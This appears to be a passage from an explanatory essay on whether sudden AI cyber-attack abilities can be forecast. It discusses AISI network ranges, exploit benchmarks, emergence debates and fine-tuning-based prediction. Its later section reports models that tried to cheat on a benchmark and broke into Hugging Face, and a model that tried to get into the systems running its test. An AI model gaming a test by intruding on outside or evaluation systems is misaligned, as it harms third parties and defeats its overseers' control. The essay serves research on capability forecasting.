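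The real attack is surely messier than this. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, AISI's chart of the results divides the 32 steps into nine milestones, so a run might stall in several places. AISI describes a stall of this kind in Cooling Tower, where the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network and never got far enough to be tested properly on the industrial equipment.

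A model in these simulations can also usually retry a failed step. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit. So for much of the attack, q is closer to the chance of getting past a step before the budget runs out than to the chance of getting it right the first time. AISI's *Are AI evaluations keeping pace with agent performance on cyber tasks?* warns that standard limits like this one may make models look less capable than they are.

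The model could also retry freely, because the simulated company had no active defenders and there was no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. If defenders were watching the network and responding, one noisy mistake might end the attack, so accuracy on each step would matter more. For this reason, AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

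### Sixteen abilities and one cliff

ExploitBench, a test by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, shows in more detail where models fail. It uses 41 bugs, all since fixed, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix for the bug, and has to write an exploit. A program then checks the result for 16 abilities, grouped into five levels. The highest level is code execution, meaning the attacker can run any program in the part of the browser under attack.

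In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 21 of the 41 bugs. No other model did so on any bug with the same harness, the software that lets a model take actions and see the results. One other model did so on two bugs with its own private harness.

All the models could trigger the bugs. Opus 4.6 and later models could also gain some control inside a protective barrier that V8 puts around web programs. Only Mythos Preview reliably got past the barrier, doing so for more than half of the bugs. The earlier models therefore showed part of the skill, but an observer could not have predicted from their scores how soon a model would reach the next level.

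One of the exploits suggests that Mythos Preview could find a strategy as well as carry one out. Lee and another expert had privately discussed the same plan and dismissed it as too complex, and Lee knew of no public information about the technique. The exploit worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known ones for the same bug were unreliable.

The gap between models was less absolute on ExploitGym, a larger test with 898 bugs and a two-hour limit. Mythos Preview exploited the intended bug in 157 cases (17%), and Opus 4.6 did so in 15 (1.7%). GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, though the bugs and harness may differ from those in Anthropic's test.

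### Whether the jump comes from the score

Wei and colleagues started the debate about sudden abilities in 2022, when they defined emergent abilities as ones that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and so can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models (quoted in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, 2025). Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness comes from the choice of score. An all-or-nothing score, such as whether the whole answer is exactly right, stays near zero and then rises sharply, while a gradual score, such as the probability the model gives to the right answer, rises smoothly in the same models.

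The table shows how this can happen in the 32-step attack. It applies the equal-steps model to a series of imaginary systems, each with half the error rate of the one before.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps completed | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 97.5% | 21.7 | 44% |
| 98.75% | 26.2 | 67% |

The middle column shows progress much earlier than the last column, with the second system already getting through more than a quarter of the attack. From the last column alone, a reader would conclude that the first two systems can't do the task and that the ability appeared around the third.

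*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) states the same effect as a formula. If p is the chance that a model gets N tokens in a row right, in the sense that each is among its top few predictions, and S is the size of the model, then

−log p ∝ N · S^(−α)

where α is a positive constant. The right-hand side shrinks smoothly as the model grows, but p itself stays near zero and then climbs, and a larger N makes the climb sharper.

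This explains only some jumps. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used a gradual, probability-based score on two standard question sets and still saw performance stay flat until a threshold. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that some jumps persist when researchers change the score. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found abilities that appeared abruptly during training, at times that depended on the random starting weights. Each appeared when the network learned a particular attention pattern, and copying that pattern into an earlier version of the same network made the ability appear sooner. *From Approximation to Emergence* also takes the view that many reported jumps come partly from the score or from mixing different tasks, while some are real transitions.

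The cyber results are also mixed. Cheng and colleagues found steady exponential growth on a test that measures how much simulated money a model can steal through faulty smart contracts (programs that hold digital currency). Mythos Preview's total of $35 million was about 75% more than the next model's, and the totals for Anthropic's recent models had been doubling every 0.7 months. In The Last Ones, the average number of steps completed also rose much less sharply than the number of finished runs. But ExploitBench records 16 intermediate abilities, and its results still show a jump at one particular level.

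It's hard to say more because outsiders have so few data points. Wei and colleagues' definition compares models of different sizes, and Anthropic has not published the size of Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. A smooth but steep curve would look like a jump if the company released one model near the bottom and the next near the top. The two versions of Mythos Preview show that large changes can also occur during a single model's training.

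### Why finished attacks matter anyway

A smoother score makes progress easier to track, but the change in finished attacks is still real. A company whose network stops every attack after 16 steps is in a different position once some attacks finish. Snell and colleagues make the same point about policy, where the outcome people care about is often all-or-nothing.

An attacker also needs only one success. A model that succeeds in 3 runs out of 10 has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries. At a success rate of 1%, the chance is only 10% in ten tries but 95% in 300. An attacker who can retry cheaply and unnoticed may therefore succeed well before the model becomes reliable, and the price of an attempt matters as much as the success rate.

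Carlini and colleagues give an example of that price. Their search for bugs in OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost under $50, but they could not have known in advance which run would find it. Other runs produced several dozen more findings, so the rest of the money was not wasted.

### Training a weaker model to see what a stronger one will do

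If abilities can appear this quickly, it would help to predict them one model in advance. Extrapolation works well once a model has begun to improve on a task. Snell and colleagues studied the harder case, in which every available model still scores at chance. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that with more fine-tuning data, it appears in weaker models still.

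They describe performance with a line that is flat up to a threshold and then rises:

performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, its error at predicting ordinary text, which falls as models improve. B is the score from guessing, A is the slope after the threshold, and E is the loss at which the ability appears. They then fit how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

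E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C come from fine-tuning weak models on different amounts of data. Reducing D to the few examples that would fit in a prompt then gives a prediction for a model with no fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted this to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four predictions were accurate. On exam questions and school word problems, the method could predict the threshold using models trained with about a quarter of the computing power. On common-sense questions and judging whether sentences are grammatical, it needed models trained with about half.

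They also tried a harder programming benchmark, on which Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of problems. The method predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger model in the series to test this on.

A factor of four in computing power gives little warning compared with an OpenAI forecast that Snell and colleagues cite, which was made from a thousand times less computing power but only for abilities that have already begun to appear. They also warn that their method may work less well for agents that have to combine many skills, as a cyberattack requires. Fine-tuning a weaker model on single exercises may be a poor guide to whether a stronger one can chain them, since practice on single steps carried over poorly to whole tasks in the list-editing experiments.

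Nobody fully understands why the threshold moves, either. Fine-tuning may speed up a change that would have come later, or it may bring out an ability the model already has. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists this as an open question. The second possibility is worrying for a safety test because the weaker model would already have been closer to dangerous than its score indicated.

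Other methods measure very small success rates. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one called PassUntil, which can distinguish tiny chances of success that an ordinary test would round to zero. It also makes the chance of solving a given problem predictable from small models. The method suits a case like Firefox, where Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a related method for very rare harmful behavior. It uses a small sample to estimate how bad the worst response would be across a much larger number of requests.

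None of this provides a dependable warning for frontier models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that predicting performance on particular tasks remains difficult even with carefully chosen scores. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* tested warning signals on small transformers, and reports that its results may not carry over because a company trains each frontier model only once. The company therefore has no similar runs in which the ability failed to appear, and without those it can't measure how often a warning would be false.

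### Whether anyone saw the Hugging Face intrusion coming

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. They got in without human help, using at least three previously unknown security flaws in the two companies' systems.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the models' ability to carry out the intrusion should not have surprised anyone, although the details would have been hard to predict. ExploitBench and ExploitGym had shown that models could turn real bugs into working attacks. AISI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 could consistently take over a simulated company network, and Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tasks. The security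 firm Irregular had seen GPT-5.6 Sol find unknown flaws in widely used software. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, by abstatisticalconsulting, makes the narrower claim that the intrusion required no jump beyond the ability that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had already shown.

That narrower claim is convincing, but people could foresee the intrusion because they had already tested models able to carry it out. The claim doesn't establish that anyone could have predicted those models from earlier ones. Epoch AI's own index of cyber ability shows Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol far above the previous trend. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, faster than its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

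So the benchmarks gave a few months' warning of the intrusion, from Mythos Preview's results in April to the report in July, but little warning of Mythos Preview itself. Even the estimate of a few months seems too high, because outsiders could not have tested the unreleased model.

Epoch AI also separates what the models were able to do from what they chose to do, and its argument covers only their abilities. An earlier incident had hinted at what a model might choose to do. When AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible challenge, the model tried to get into the systems running the test.

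### A range that was meant to last

AISI followed The Last Ones with harder simulations. It spent five months building the hardest, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier simulations, which contained a weak path for the model to find, Zero Energy has no deliberate way in and follows many of the practices that security experts recommend.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the details.

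| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a true success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence. Success was easier than it would be in an ordinary company because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The scores may therefore be higher than the models would achieve against Zero Energy as AISI designed it.

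The result surprised AISI, which built the test. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote its chief executive, Henry de Zoete. That surprise counts against a broad reading of Epoch AI's argument, since AISI had more cyber results than almost anyone and had just spent five months trying to stay ahead of the models.

Tests of single skills showed a much smaller change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on individual network attack tasks and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. The scores were 85% and 100% for finding and exploiting bugs, and 51% and 52% for avoiding detection. But a model that succeeds at each step 94% of the time would finish a twenty-step attack 29% of the time, and one that succeeds at each step 85% of the time would finish only 4% of the time.

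But greater reliability may be only part of the explanation. AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, behavior it had not seen before in its ranges. If Zero Energy requires that kind of research, GPT-5.6 Sol lacked a necessary skill and would probably have failed however many times it tried. The scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, but a record of where GPT-5.6 Sol stopped in each attempt would help.

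Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Its tests and AISI's use different targets, so the results don't conflict, but they leave some doubt about how the models would do against the best-defended systems. That doubt bears on the models' "Critical" rating, which OpenAI uses for a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. AISI says its results support that rating for both models.

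### How far this counts as transfer

Transfer is improvement on a task that a model was not trained on, and the cyber results would be the most important example of it if Anthropic's account is complete. Several facts fit that account. Mythos Preview improved on browsers, operating systems and smart contracts together, as one would expect from a general gain in programming skill. Cyber ability has also grown at about the same pace as software ability. AISI puts the doubling time at 4.7 months for cyber ability and, using results from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a software task models can complete, at 4.2 months for software ability. A second company also reached a similar level within weeks, judging by GPT-5.5, which finished 3 of 10 runs. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions skeptics who make the same comparison across a range of cyber benchmarks.

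All of these facts are also consistent with both companies having trained on similar security tasks at about the same time. Outcome reward works well for finding a bug and proving it exists, because a program can check the result. Anthropic used such a checker in its search for memory bugs and reports no false positives from it. Security is therefore an obvious source of training tasks for any company that wants more, whether or not it wants a model that can attack.

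Mythos Preview clearly met the conditions under which small models combined skills. It already knew how to read code, debug it and use software tools, and its makers describe general gains in autonomy, which suggests practice on long tasks. Transfer from these abilities to attacks very probably explains some of the gain. How much is unknown, and we can't estimate it from the jump from 2 exploits to 181, because either a modest general improvement or a large amount of direct practice could have produced that jump.

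*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* proposes a way to test alarms that would also help here. A developer would train comparison models without the training signal that a particular ability needs, and see whether the ability appears anyway. For cyberattacks, the developer would remove security exercises and discussions of exploits from one copy's training and leave everything else alone. If that copy wrote nearly as many Firefox exploits as the original, transfer would be the main explanation. The experiment would be very expensive at the scale of Mythos Preview, but a series of smaller models could show whether the gap between the two copies shrinks as general coding ability improves.
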